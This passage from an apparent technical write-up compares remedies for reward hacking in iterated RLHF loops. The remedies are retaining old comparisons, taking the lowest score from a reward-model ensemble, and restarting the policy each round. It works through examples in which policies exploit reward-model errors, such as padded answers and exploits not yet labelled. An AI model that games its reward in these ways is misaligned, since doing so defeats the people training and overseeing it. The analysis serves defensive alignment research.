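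Keeping old comparisons is already common. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual online procedure as adding each round's new pairs to all the earlier ones, which is close to the algorithm in the first row of Farina and Perdomo's bounds. Keeping old comparisons was also the best way of handling data in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Of the remedies in this family, it has the strongest support from theory and from evidence on reward models.

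Refitting the reward model on all past comparisons takes more computing time but no extra labels. If each round adds n comparisons, T rounds of complete refits process nT(T + 1)/2 comparisons, compared with nT when each round uses only the newest data. Over 20 rounds, that is 210n compared with 20n. Reward model training is usually a small part of the total computation, so complete refits are often practical. Drawing a fixed-size sample from each round's data limits the computation, with some loss of quality.

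The shrinking share of new data is a bigger worry. In round 20, only 5% of the comparisons come from the latest policy. A flexible reward model can still learn to penalize a new exploit from them without changing its other scores, but a small one has to trade off errors on new answers against errors on old ones, which count for 19 times as much in total. Old labels also go out of date if developers change their instructions to labellers. Giving recent rounds extra weight would help with both problems, but it would bring back some of the overshoot that the old data removed.

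A stored reward model keeps its mistakes. Suppose the reward model from round 1 overrates padded answers by 1 point and the three later models do not. Averaging the four models' scores still leaves a bonus of 0.25 for padding. With Wolf and colleagues' λ of 0.0001, an exactly optimised policy would raise the log-odds of a padded answer by 2,500, so the exploit would return in full. Taking the lowest score removes the bonus unless all four models make the same error, which is plausible when they all start from the same pretrained network. The old comparisons include the labels that corrected the mistake, which may be part of why combining data worked better than combining models in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. An ensemble also requires running every past model on each answer the policy produces in training.

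Restarting the policy from its base model complements the old data by making each round's answers depend only on the current reward model, as the basic theory assumes. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that depend on the whole history of models, but the extension covers only the sequence of rounds that took place. It doesn't guarantee that a mixture of those models would be stable if deployed afterwards.

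A restarted policy also begins by giving ordinary answers, so the reward model has to be accurate on those as well as on the previous policy's extreme ones. The first round's comparisons cover ordinary answers, and a developer who discards those comparisons loses that coverage.

The direct evidence for restarts comes from Wolf and colleagues, who found that policies collapsed when each round continued from the last. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) similarly avoids further fine-tuning the previous round's policy and reward model, to limit overfitting to the same data. Both models improved in the second round, but it ran only two rounds. The drawback of restarting is that each round repeats the policy training of the rounds before it, and the policy can move only as far as one round of training takes it.

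### Exploits that no past policy found

All of these methods protect the loop only on the kinds of answers that some earlier policy has produced. Stability is also defined only on the data that the models brought about, so a mixture can be perfectly stable while every reward model in it badly overrates a kind of answer that no policy has yet produced.

Storing every output would not help in Gauthier and colleagues' linear loop, because all the outputs lie on one line. KataGo's retained games protected it against earlier ring attacks, but each new adversary from Tseng and colleagues still found another.

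People also label far fewer answers than the policy generates during training. Suppose the base policy gives a certain kind of answer once in a million tries, and people label 2,000 of its answers per round. Over four rounds, the chance that they label even one such answer is about 0.8%. Policy training is more likely to produce one, and if the reward model overrates it, training can make that kind of answer common within a single round. Labellers then see it only after the policy has exploited it.

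*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* makes a related criticism of the usual procedure, which samples passively and relies on the policy's own randomness to find anything new. Later methods add a bonus for answers about which the reward model is uncertain, so that people label them early. Taking the lowest score from an ensemble does the opposite by steering the policy away from answers on which the models disagree. Developers could use both by training one policy with the bonus to collect comparisons and another with the lowest score to release.
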